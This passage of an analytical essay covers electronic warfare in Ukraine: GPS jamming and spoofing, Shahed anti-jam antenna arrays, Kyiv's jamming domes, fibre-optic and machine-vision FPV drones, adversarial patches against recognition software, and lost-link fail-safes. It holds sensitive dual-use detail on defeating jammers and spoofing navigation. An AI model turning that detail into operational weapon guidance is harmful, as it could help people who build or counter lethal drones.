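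The model's inputs are hard to estimate. A University of Kent comment on the paper objected that users must guess some probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure, including the effect of the attack. Axelrod and Iliev offer some benchmarks, such as a finding that others independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of browser flaws in three years, which suggests high persistence. But they also call estimating the gains the most pressing task for further research.

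Window only partly fits the model. Its effect faded over months, whereas in the model a method either keeps working or fails completely. The model also has no separate term for an opponent copying the method, so the British would have had to subtract the expected harm from German copying from the gain. They overestimated that harm, and each month they waited, they lost bombers that Window might have saved.

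### Secrecy and testing

The model assumes that the owner knows the method works. The British had run trials and forecast that chaff would cut losses by a third, but on the first night the loss rate was three-quarters lower than in earlier Hamburg raids. A year after the original approval, the factories were still cutting the strips to the wrong size.

The die game can show what a public test might be worth. Suppose a test would let the owner find and repair any fault, but would also help opponents prepare, reducing persistence from 0.9 to 0.5. If the method is useful only in an emergency, represented by a six, a working secret method is worth 3.08 and a tested one 1.60 (bottom row of the table). Secrecy is then better only if the owner is at least 52 per cent sure that the untested method works (1.60 ÷ 3.08). If the method is useful on any roll, a working secret method is worth 4.20 and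 a tested one 3.60, so the owner would have to be at least 86 per cent sure.

Those percentages depend on invented inputs, but the trade-off applies to any emergency method, including measures against a rogue AI. A public test may reveal the method and make it ineffective, but without any test its effect remains unknown. A private trial against a close copy of the target can reduce this doubt without revealing the method, if the copy is accurate and the trial stays private.

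How much a public test helps opponents depends on what they do with the knowledge. The Germans understood the principle of Window, the British chaff, by October 1942 at the latest. Their defences were still unprepared nine months later, partly because secrecy about Düppel, their own chaff, had discouraged work on countering it. They changed their tactics within three days of the first Hamburg raid.

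## Satellite-navigation jamming in Ukraine, 2022–2026

Many of the guided weapons in the war in Ukraine calculate their own position from the signals of navigation satellites, such as those of the American Global Positioning System (GPS), and steer towards stored target coordinates. They need no control link, unlike the night fighters that Window disrupted, which relied on a controller who tracked them from the ground. But they do need the satellite signals, which both armies jam. Russia has jammed the signals to disrupt Western shells, rockets and bombs, and Ukraine has done so to disrupt Russia's long-range Shahed drones.

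### A faint signal from 20,000 kilometres away

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres above the Earth, and their signals are extremely weak on arrival. *Jamming JDAM*, a 2023 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, compares them with the signal of the Zhitel, a Russian jammer with a reported power of 10 kilowatts. The GPS signal arrives at about −127 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt). The Zhitel's signal starts at 70 dBm, loses 123 to 126 decibels over 30 kilometres and arrives at −53 to −56 dBm. The interference is therefore 71 to 74 decibels stronger than the satellite signal, or more than 10 million times as strong. The processing gain of the basic civilian GPS signal, about 43 decibels, makes up only part of the difference. Operators can strengthen their link to a jammed drone by moving closer to it, but they can't strengthen the satellite signal this way.

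Ukrainian specialists can locate such a powerful transmitter and direct artillery at it. The transmitter can also block the Russians' own receivers, since some signals from Russia's GLONASS satellites are similar to GPS signals. According to RUSI, the Russian army regularly jams itself.

Spoofing gives the receiver a false position instead of none. A receiver measures how long signals from at least four satellites took to arrive and converts the times into distances. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a false signal delayed by that long makes the satellite seem 300 metres farther away. A spoofer can shift the calculated position in a chosen direction by adjusting the delays for several satellites together. If the false position is one kilometre north of the true one, the autopilot corrects to the south, and the weapon lands one kilometre south of its target.

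American weapons can use an encrypted military signal, M-code, which an opponent cannot generate. But an electronic warfare expert told RUSI that an opponent might receive the real signal, alter it subtly and retransmit it at higher power. Strong enough jamming can also block M-code.

Most of these weapons have a backup inertial system. It measures acceleration and rotation and adds up the movement since the last known position, so small errors accumulate. Tymofii Yurkov, co-founder of the Ukrainian jammer maker Contra-Drone, said in an interview with РБК-Україна (*Чи є купол РЕБ над Києвом та чому кружляють "Шахеди"*, 2026) that a Shahed with good inertial navigation drifts by about 1 per cent of the distance flown. If it loses the satellite signal 25 kilometres from its target, it misses by about 250 metres.

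### Western shells, rockets and bombs

The best-documented loss of accuracy is in Excalibur, a GPS-guided 155-millimetre artillery shell. Ukrainian researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023 around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* reports that the share of confirmed hits fell from a high of 55 per cent to 7 per cent in July and 6 per cent in August. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments in May 2024 and reported a similar fall, from more than 50 per cent early in 2023 to less than 10 per cent some months later.

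The assessment attributed Excalibur's decline to jamming, but cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many of these landed unobserved. Other Western guided shells also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody could explain why. Jamming was probably the main cause of Excalibur's decline, but it may not account for all of it.

Nobody had restored the shell's accuracy when the Post published its report, at least nine months after the shell's worst results. Ukrainian officials said the United States had stopped supplying it about six months before the report. Gunners had largely stopped using it before then because each shot required time-consuming calculations and programming. The New York Times' *Some U.S. Weapons Stymied by Russian Jamming in Ukraine* also quotes two artillery commanders who said the army had stopped using it.

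The Ukrainian documents contain no assessment of GMLRS, the guided rockets that HIMARS launchers fire, so no comparable hit rate is available. Officials told the Post that jamming could make the rockets miss by 15 metres or more. A miss of that size matters little against a large depot, but it means a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge lands in the water. One official said HIMARS had become "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war, but Kyiv still considered the rockets effective overall.

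The Ukrainians sometimes used drones to attack known jammers before firing the rockets, and the Americans were adding equipment to the launchers to improve their positioning. In January 2024 the Ukrainian command also asked for M26 rockets, an older type that jamming cannot affect because it is unguided. The M26 scatters small bombs over a wide area, which makes up for some of the lost precision.

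JDAM kits turn ordinary bombs into guided ones by adding a GPS receiver, an inertial system and movable tail fins. RUSI cites published accuracies of 5 metres with GPS and 30 metres without it. Ukraine introduced a winged version, with a range of about 80 kilometres, in February 2023. Within weeks, bombs were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. The larger misses far exceed the 30 metres expected from the inertial system alone. A long glide gives errors more time to grow, and Russian jammers also disrupted the navigation of some aircraft, so some bombs may have been released with the wrong starting position.

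The United States delivered more jam-resistant guidance systems in May 2023, about three months after the bomb's first use. The Russians increased their jamming over the summer, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July. The bomb remained useful because its hit rate was still above 60 per cent for much of the year. This response came much faster than the one for Excalibur, although the July low shows that it did not solve the problem.

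To counter jamming, the US Air Force also ordered seekers that steer JDAM-ER winged bombs towards GPS jammers (The War Zone, *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers*). The contract was worth $23.6 million, and the work was expected to finish by October 2025, according to the notice in Defense Daily. A jammer's crew facing these bombs would have to choose between jamming to protect a nearby target and staying silent to protect themselves.

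Weapons with very similar components performed differently under jamming. Nearly 90 per cent of the GBU-39 small-diameter bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, while a version launched from the ground by rocket proved ineffective. The documents attribute the air-dropped bomb's success to its small size, which makes it harder to detect and intercept, but size would not protect its receiver from jamming. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile was less susceptible because it does not rely on GPS alone and can compare the terrain below it with a stored map.

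### Antennas that cancel jammers by direction

Russia received its first Iranian Shahed drones in August 2022 and then began building its own version, the Geran. The early drones carried a warhead of about 50 kilograms along a preset route and could not communicate with anyone after launch. *From Shahed to Geran*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces their development. The clearest sequence of changes is in the satellite-navigation antenna.

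An antenna with several elements can cancel interference because the difference in a signal's arrival time between elements depends on its direction. Suppose two elements are half a wavelength apart, about 9.5 centimetres at the main GPS frequency. A satellite directly overhead is equally far from both, so its signal arrives in step, and adding the two outputs doubles it. A jammer on the horizon, in line with the elements, is half a wavelength farther from one than from the other, so its signal arrives half a cycle out of step and the two copies cancel. For a jammer in another direction, a processor shifts one output until the copies cancel.

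An antenna array with N elements can cancel at most N − 1 jammers. The processor multiplies each element's output by an adjustable weight, then adds the results. Each jammer it cancels imposes one equation on the weights. With N jammers in different directions, the only solution is generally to set every weight to zero, which would also remove the satellite signals.

The practical limit may be lower because a strong reflection from a building acts as another jammer. The array also weakens signals from satellites in nearly the same direction as the interference. The receiver can lose some of these signals and still work, because it needs four satellites and often has more in view.

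According to Militarnyi's *Kometa*, the manufacturer of the Russian Kometa antenna claims that it withstands 100,000 times as much interference as an ordinary receiver. With that much protection, a jammer that could just block an ordinary receiver from 30 kilometres away would have to come within about 95 metres in free space. Adding jammers in other directions is more practical, because an antenna array with N elements can cancel interference from at most N − 1 directions.

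| When the antenna appeared on the drone | Elements | Jammers it can cancel, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, Iranian Nasir | 4 | 3 |
| Mid-2023, Russian Kometa-M4 | 4 | 3 |
| January 2025, Chinese, in a circle | 8 | 7 |
| March 2025, Chinese, in two rings | 16 | 15 |
| June 2025, Chinese, in a square | 16 | 15 |
| End of 2025, Russian Kometa-M16 | 16 | 15 |

Adding antenna elements did not always help. By March 2024, Russian weapons other than the Geran carried an eight-element Kometa, which apparently consisted of two four-element modules side by side. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77 per cent in February to 97 per cent in May. What appears to be a Russian technical report attributes the problem to the antenna's layout and recommends placing the eight elements in a circle. CSIS is not certain that the Geran ever carried the faulty model. If it did, the corrected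 layout appeared about eight months after the May peak.

CSIS describes the Russian development cycle as lasting weeks. Individual parts can reach the battlefield that quickly. A drone shot down on 15 October 2025 contained a satellite receiver installed on 8 October. New antenna designs came more slowly. The table shows gaps of two or three months between them even in the busiest period, and much longer gaps before it.

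By the summer of 2025 the Russians seemed to be ahead. A member of Night Watch, a Ukrainian jamming team, agreed in an interview with Trench Art (2025) that Ukraine was losing the war on the Shaheds. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) lists the 16-element antennas among the reasons strikes had become more effective, along with short flights to targets near the border, and cameras and modems that let operators correct the route. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told AFP that the drone's parts came off the shelf but gave it many of the capabilities of US military GPS equipment (Al-Monitor, 2026).

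The Ukrainians responded with more jammers. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine has months before Russian drones get satellite navigation* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as Flash who advises Ukraine's president, said a Shahed anywhere over Kyiv should have, for example, 32 jammers operating around it. He said the network needed sites "literally on every building". A 32-element antenna could cancel up to 31 jammers, and a company that has reportedly supplied Russia has already shown such an antenna (Militarnyi's *Supplier of CRPA Antennas for Russian Drones Unveils New 32-Element Model*). Each extra element on a drone may require another jammer within reach of every point on its route.

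### What the Air Force means by "lost"

After each large attack, the Ukrainian Air Force reports how many drones Russia launched, how many the defenders shot down and how many were "locationally lost". Analysts often treat the last figure as a measure of electronic warfare. The figures for three nights come from Odessa Journal, UNITED24 Media and Interfax-Ukraine.

| Night | Launched | Lost | Share lost, per cent |
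|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 23 | 22 |
| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 50 | 45 |
| 26–27 February 2025 | 166 | 72 | 43 |

In early 2026 an Air Force official claimed that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans on some nights, so the share may have stayed near this level despite the new antennas. But these figures cover individual nights, and the official's describes the better ones, so they cannot show a steady trend.

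Drones can also be lost without being jammed. Air Force spokesman Ilia Yevlash said in Obozrevatel's *Locationally lost drone* (2024) that a lost drone might have been badly made or run out of fuel. Many of the drones in these attacks are decoys. Yurii Ihnat, another Air Force spokesman, described unidentified drones that fly with the Shaheds and regularly crash harmlessly under jamming (Euromaidan Press' *Russian Armed Forces increasingly deploy unidentified drones alongside Shaheds*). In the report for 27 February, the Air Force called all 72 lost drones simulators. Russia could therefore raise the share of drones lost by launching more decoys, even if jamming's effectiveness against armed drones did not change.

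The share of drones lost also depends on how many are shot down, because a drone that has been shot down cannot then get lost. On 2 October the defenders shot down 78 drones, leaving 27, of which 23 were lost. On 27 February they shot down 90, leaving 76, of which 72 were lost. Among the drones that were not shot down, the share lost rose only from 85 to 95 per cent. Much of the apparent doubling in the share of all drones lost came from a fall in the share shot down, from 74 to 54 per cent.

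The measure can also understate the effect of jamming. A drone that circles in search of a signal is easier to shoot down, and it then counts as shot down rather than jammed. A drone that jamming pushes into the wrong building counts as a hit. The totals are also inconsistent over time, because drones that crossed from one region to another could disappear from the statistics until the Air Force changed its tracking in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026).

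It is also unclear how well Ukraine can steer the drones it spoofs. In December 2024, UNITED24 Media, citing an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, reported that electronic warfare was redirecting Shaheds into Russian and Belarusian airspace. Two years later, Beskrestnov said that electronic warfare could not direct a Shahed to a specific area. Both may be right, since pushing a drone off course is easier than controlling where it lands, and the drones' antennas improved in between.

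The share of drones that hit something can be measured without deciding which drones count as "lost". CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* puts this share at 15 to 20 per cent in late 2025, with about 5,000 launches a month, which would mean 750 to 1,000 hits a month. However, the share reflects the combined effects of jamming, guns, missiles and interceptor drones.

### Two domes over Kyiv

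Ukrainians call the dense network of satellite-navigation jammers around Kyiv a dome. Yurkov said in November 2026 that it was more than a year old and that its number of systems had more than tripled in a year. By his account, the dome protects particular objects better than it protects the city. With an error of 250 metres, a drone aimed at a bridge hits the water, but one aimed at an electricity substation may hit a block of flats. Yurkov wants an error of 2 to 3 kilometres, so that the drones come down outside Kyiv. If a jammed drone drifts by 1 per cent of the distance it flies, that would mean jamming it for the last 200 to 300 kilometres of its flight.

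Russia's next defense against satellite-navigation jamming also made its drones more controllable. In the summer of 2025, Russia began fitting Gerans with Chinese mesh radios, which turn each drone into a relay for the others, so the signal can take another route if one relay drops out. An operator in Russia could then watch live video from a drone over Ukraine and redirect it in flight, which was impossible with the original version. According to Beskrestnov, this led to massed attacks on bridges, warehouses and businesses.

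The radio link gave the Ukrainians a second signal to jam. In a few weeks they built a second jamming dome, with antennas and equipment at hundreds of sites across Kyiv, and Beskrestnov said it forced the Russians to pause and upgrade their drones (Safronov (2026), in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*). The drones can change frequency, so the jammers have to change with them. Yurkov said the dome almost always suppressed the mesh network completely in the city, while trains and convoys elsewhere remained exposed.

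On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones. They killed nine people and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy, among other places (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026). Beskrestnov wrote that one jamming dome now blocked GPS guidance and the other blocked radio control, so the drones were relying on their autonomous guidance and striking the city practically "at random" (translated in UNITED24 Media, *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*).

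Beskrestnov knows the equipment well, but he also advises the government that built the domes, and he did not say how many drones lost each kind of guidance. According to 24 Канал's *ВСУ делают все, что в их силах* (2026), he posted again the next day and now blamed the hits on buildings on programming errors in the drones' steep descent towards the city, not on jamming. If so, the domes did not cause at least some of the scatter. Yurkov's account supports the claim that the radio link no longer works over Kyiv, though Contra-Drone has a commercial interest in saying so.

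Neither of them shows that the drones chose their own targets. The follow-up post describes a new optical navigation system called Susanin, which is immune to radio interference but still inaccurate. A drone without Susanin continues on inertial navigation from its last satellite position, using a compass and an altimeter, towards a point that a person entered before launch. Some drones do search for targets with onboard software, but Yurkov said this was much rarer in Shaheds and mainly for moving or small targets. The evidence indicates that Russian operators could no longer correct the drones' course over Kyiv, and that many came down in places nobody had selected.

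Beskrestnov expects that within six months to a year Russia will have enough Rassvet satellites, its counterpart to Starlink, to guide drones. Ukraine would then need a third, entirely different jamming system, because "there is no universal solution". A working satellite connection could also let Russian operators regain control of their drones over Kyiv. For now, jamming there prevents operators from redirecting a drone but does not bring it down. According to Beskrestnov, drones that lose remote guidance are normally programmed to keep searching for a target until they run out of fuel.

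## Small attack drones in Ukraine: from radio links to cables and onboard vision

Most of the small attack drones at the front in Ukraine need a pilot for the whole flight, unlike the Shaheds over Kyiv, which can fly to stored coordinates. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, so these are called first-person-view (FPV) drones. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, credits drones with 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (quoted in Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

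The radio link to the pilot was the drones' obvious weakness, and soldiers on both sides have jammed it since 2023. Drone makers first moved the signal to other frequencies. Later they replaced the radio link with a cable, or gave the drone enough vision to finish the attack without the pilot's signal.

### Trench jammers

A radio-controlled FPV drone uses two links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video it sends back. In 2023 the main bands were around 868 and 915 megahertz. The video was analogue, so a soldier with a portable receiver could watch it and work out what the drone was about to hit.

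Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* describes the jammers that soldiers use against the drones' command link. A backpack model runs for up to eight hours on its battery. A trench model weighs 20 to 50 kilograms and needs a generator and fuel brought to the position. An antenna that transmits in all directions typically protects a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A directional antenna can reach several kilometres, but its beam is often only 10 to 60 degrees wide, so the operator has to know where the drone is.

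A jammer's short radius is often enough, because the drone flies towards the jammer while the pilot stays kilometres behind. If the link fails 250 metres from the target, the pilot of a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour cannot correct its course for the last 15 seconds.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the success rate of drones without onboard guidance at about 10 to 20 per cent. Some of the failures have causes other than jamming. Inexperienced pilots miss, and a drone can lose its signal by flying too far or behind a building.

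Jammers also disrupt their own side. Oleksii Dubynka, a consultant for the Ukrainian charity Come Back Alive, told Ukrainska Pravda that soldiers misused most of the equipment or jammed their own units' drones with it. Some hid the antennas in metal boxes, which block the signal.

### Changing frequency and hopping

The simplest way to avoid a jammer is to use a frequency it does not cover. Molloy reports that by 2024–2025 FPV drones were using frequencies from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200. According to the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, 20 per cent of Russian drones in one part of the front in 2025 used 400 to 490 megahertz, 30 per cent used 720 to 1,020, and the rest used 2,100 to 2,300.

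A brigade's electronic warfare officer with the call sign Istek told Ukrainska Pravda about a drone that hit the brigade because nobody could jam it. Its chip supported frequencies from 300 to 1,100 megahertz, so the Russians could switch to any of them by updating the software. The brigade now orders jammers for frequencies that the Russians could use but don't yet.

Covering every possible frequency weakens a jammer. The three bands that Beskrestnov listed add up to 590 megahertz. If a drone's command link occupies 1 megahertz, a jammer that spreads its power evenly over all three bands puts only 1/590 of it on the link's frequency. Received power falls with the square of distance in free space, so the jammer's reach shrinks by a factor of about 24, the square root of 590. A jammer that could reach 5 kilometres with all its power on the link's frequency would reach only about 200 metres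 when covering all three bands.

Changing frequency costs the drone maker little. It may require only different software or another radio module, although lower frequencies need longer antennas (a quarter-wavelength antenna is about 8 centimetres long at 915 megahertz and 25 at 300). Jamming the drones across the whole front costs far more. Kvertus, a Ukrainian manufacturer, estimated in 2025 that covering all 1,300 kilometres would take 6,000 of its jammers and 300 detection systems, at a cost of about $120 million, or $93,000 per kilometre. The company had raised a tenth of the total. Its system then covered 300 to 1,500 megahertz, so it would have missed half the drones in Beskrestnov's example.

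With frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver change channel many times a second, in a sequence that looks random to anyone else. Jamming all the channels at once shortens the jammer's reach by the amount just calculated. A jammer that follows the signal instead must, at 100 hops a second, detect each transmission and retune in less than 10 milliseconds. Jamming a quarter of the channels may achieve little, because if the link repeats each command, the drone can miss a quarter of the transmissions and still respond to the pilot.

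Frequency hopping requires digital radios that stay synchronised, but it also makes the video much harder to intercept, so soldiers on the ground lose a source of warning. Molloy describes other drones that use SIM cards instead of dedicated radio links and connect to their operators through the Ukrainian mobile networks Kyivstar and Vodafone. The Ukrainians would have to jam their own phones to block these connections.

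None of these changes protects the drone on its final approach if the jammer is on the target. The jammer in the example covers the last 200 metres even with its power spread over 590 megahertz.

### A cable instead of a radio

On 7 March 2024 Beskrestnov reported that some Russian FPV drones were trailing a glass fibre about as thin as a hair. The drone carries the reel and unwinds the fibre as it flies, much as the German Hs 293B was designed to do with wire. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so jammers cannot disrupt the link and radio detectors give no warning.

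Ukrainian units copied the method within a week, according to Molloy, but producing enough cable took much longer. One Ukrainian manufacturer said it had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, 20 kilometres would have cost $40,000. Ukrainian companies later wound Chinese fibre onto their own reels, and domestic production grew only in 2024–2025.

The cable also adds weight. Ordinary telecommunications fibre weighs about 70 grams per kilometre, so 20 kilometres take up around 1.4 kilograms that the drone could otherwise carry as explosives or batteries. The cable catches on trees too. In the overgrown parts of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns. Around Pokrovsk, discarded fibre covered the ground and wrapped around the running gear of vehicles until they stopped.

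In January 2026 the typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres. Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres, and of Russian efforts to reach 65. Safronov (2026) reported in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* that a Chinese company was offering 100-kilometre reels in Russia. Based on the weight given above, the fibre alone would weigh about 7 kilograms, so such a reel probably suits fixed-wing drones, which both sides are adapting to cable control.

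A cable drone can also follow corridors and stairs into basements, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal. Some pilots land one beside a road, watch through its camera and take off again when a vehicle appears. One soldier told Molloy that the unit often sends a cable drone ahead to destroy the jammer so that ordinary radio drones can follow.

In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Oleksandr Pivnenko (2026), writing for Ukrinform, reports that the Guard's drones hit targets twice as often in 2026 and destroyed them more than four times as often. The cable may have contributed, but the Guard was also enlarging its drone units and improving their training and command.

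Russia countered jamming faster than Ukraine did. Both armies were jamming small drones in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian cable drones were causing the Ukrainians serious problems. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes the Ukrainian government as still racing to catch up with Russian production a year later. A Ukrainian company had flown a cable drone before the jamming race began, so cost and manufacturing caused the delay, not a lack of ideas.

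The cable made the drone easier for its own pilot to control. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment, which was impossible when a jammer cut the radio link 15 seconds before impact.

### Stopping a drone that nobody can jam

Defenders have to stop a cable drone physically. "You can't jam a cable," a Ukrainian soldier told Molloy, adding that demand for hunting shotguns was huge. Hitting such a small target with a rifle at 300 metres is nearly impossible. A shotgun's spread of pellets makes a hit more likely, but only at close range. Both armies also hang nets over roads and positions, but Ukrainska Pravda reports that some crews put their jammers under nets that weakened or blocked the signal.

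Defenders can also target the cable. In October 2026, Chapple reported in *'Smart Barbed Wire'* that Ukraine was using a fence-like device designed to snag and cut the cable. The drone can fly over the fence, but the fibre behind it sinks towards the ground. The device appeared about two and a half years after Beskrestnov first described the Russian drones.

Interceptor drones are another possible defense. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone for the first time. Interceptors cost $1,000 to $5,000, which is less than a missile but two to ten times the price of a $500 attack drone. They make more economic sense against the reconnaissance drones that find targets for FPV pilots.

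These methods lack jamming's main advantage, that one transmitter can affect every vulnerable drone in range at once. A soldier with a shotgun has to hit each drone separately, but microwave weapons might affect several at once by attacking their electronics, whether or not the drones use cables.

### Steering by camera after the link fails

Machine vision instead lets the drone continue towards the target over the last stretch, even after a jammer has cut the link. The pilot flies the drone until the target is visible and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone stores what the marked object looks like and searches each new frame for the best match. If the match is left of the drone's line of flight, the autopilot steers left. This repeats many times a second and needs no outside signal.

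Both sides have worked on such drones since at least mid-2023. Russia introduced the method on its Lancet-3 attack drone later that year, and Ukraine demonstrated its own versions in March 2024. Early results were poor. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told reporters that it was still "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. The institute thinks the Russians developed cable drones alongside machine vision so they would not have to wait for it to mature.

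CSIS gives a much more favourable account, reporting that the distance at which drones recognise targets rose from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. With autonomous navigation, including steering on the final approach, the success rate rose from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If attempts are independent, the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the success rate, or 5 to 10 drones without autonomous navigation and about 1.3 to 1.4 with it. This fits CSIS's statement that one or two drones are now enough where eight or nine were needed before.

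Those figures come from a study based on interviews with military officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. A hit, as counted here, only has to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The gain is probably real, but a comparison under the same conditions could well show a smaller one.

The location of the jammer also matters, because machine vision protects a drone from jamming only after it has locked on to a target. A drone that locks on from 1 kilometre no longer needs the pilot when it enters the 200-to-300-metre radius of a jammer on the target. But by the summer of 2024, one Ukrainian manufacturer said, the Russians were placing jammers along the front line, where they could break the link soon after launch, before the pilot could get the drone close enough to mark a target.

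In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Price has become less of an obstacle to buying more. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a drone priced around $500 with AI terminal guidance that reportedly hit a target 110 kilometres away. The software also reduces the skill a pilot needs. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

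Unlike the cable, machine vision reduces the pilot's control, because the software steers the drone. The pilot can override the software while the link holds. If the link fails 1 kilometre from the target, a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour continues for a minute during which nobody can call it off. Even if the target was chosen correctly, the person who chose it cannot respond if an ambulance drives up beside it in that minute.

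### Fooling the camera

When a drone steers by camera, the defender can also try to deceive its vision software. In 2022 the American research institute RAND published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, in which Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reported experiments on printed patterns, or adversarial patches, that make recognition software fail. They started with a simple program that sorted small pictures into categories and was right 73 per cent of the time. Altered pictures reduced its accuracy to 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything about the program, and to 18 per cent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data.

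They then attached patches to a Jeep, drove it through scrub and desert, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The attacker had full knowledge of the three recognition programs. When they inserted the patches digitally, detection fell to almost zero. At about 100 feet, the printed patches could still make the software detect the Jeep as two separate objects, but above that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

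Even a patch that worked on 99 per cent of frames would not hide a vehicle for long. At 30 frames a second, software would still detect the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to follow its movement. The researchers thought a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work against aircraft flying much higher.

RAND studied surveillance from above, whereas an attack drone flies right up to its target, so the pattern eventually becomes large enough to see. This may not help the defender much, because at 60 kilometres an hour a drone covers the last 100 feet in under two seconds. By then it is already heading for the vehicle, and confusing its software may not change its course enough to make it miss.

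In another of the RAND experiments, researchers simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, and a recognition program's score fell from 57 to 32 per cent. After they retrained the program on images with reflectors, it scored 56 per cent. They estimated that an army could distribute such an update within hours, although noticing the deception might take much longer.

The Lancet's last-second turn towards debris showed that ordinary surroundings could mislead a guidance system, although the reason is not clear from the footage. The institute noted that no available video showed a Lancet attacking a camouflaged target. CSIS reports that newer software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but that it needs constant retraining on current images because the other side keeps changing its methods.

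Ukrainian companies encrypt this software so that the Russians cannot copy it from captured drones. The encryption also hides the details an attacker would use to design a patch, but RAND's first experiment suggests this protection is limited. In that experiment, the attacker who knew almost nothing was nearly as successful as the one who knew everything.

### Turning a safe default against the drone

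The soldiers of the Ukrainian officer Secret, who held Russian drones in place until their fuel ran out, exploited a fail-safe behaviour with two simple rules: fly forward while the signal is good, and turn back when it fails. Whoever controls the interference can then choose which rule applies. (Fuel suggests a larger drone than a battery-powered FPV, but the same rules would have the same weakness on either.)

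Suppose a drone has two hours of fuel, is one hour from its target, and turns back whenever it is jammed. If each turn back takes as long as the advance before it, then after an hour the drone is still an hour away, and any further delay means it cannot arrive. The jammer has to transmit for only half of that hour, and the drone's electronics work perfectly throughout.

Each possible default gives the opponent something different.

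| Response to a lost link | What a jammer can achieve | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Land or fall | Bring the drone down | The drone, possibly to the enemy |
| Return to the last good signal | Delay it or hold it in place | The mission, if the jamming lasts |
| Continue on course | Prevent corrections | The means of stopping or redirecting it |
| Attack the marked target | Little, once the drone has locked on | The means of calling off the attack |

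A maker who cares only about reaching the target will choose a response further down the table. Landing and turning back are what an owner would want if something had gone wrong, but they are also the easiest responses for an enemy to trigger. The Russians first responded to Secret's jamming by changing route. Laichter and Moroziuk describe maps on which the Russian drones' flight paths avoid the unit's position after it began jamming. It is unclear whether the Russians also reprogrammed the drones, but some that Secret's soldiers encounter do fly on without a signal.

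In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett proposed a way for drones to continue a mission after losing contact with their operators. Before launch, soldiers would load a list of tasks, such as searching certain areas for certain vehicles. A drone that lost contact would carry out the list, estimate the position of anything it found, and fly back towards the operator until it could report. In Corbett's example, the drone does not attack, and the soldiers who receive its report decide whether to fire.

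Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher also writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes separating a weapon's permission to attack from its other permissions. A weapon that loses its link or whose sensors are no longer reliable should immediately lose permission to attack, but it could still navigate, observe, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. Jamming would then prevent an attack without making the machine useless.

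Oktenli is mainly concerned with how the weapon regains permission to fire. If one clear signal is enough, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching the interference on and off. Oktenli therefore recommends removing permission at once but restoring it slowly, after the evidence has stayed good for a while, a separate sensor has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh approval. Permission should also lapse if the target track or the software changes before the weapon fires.

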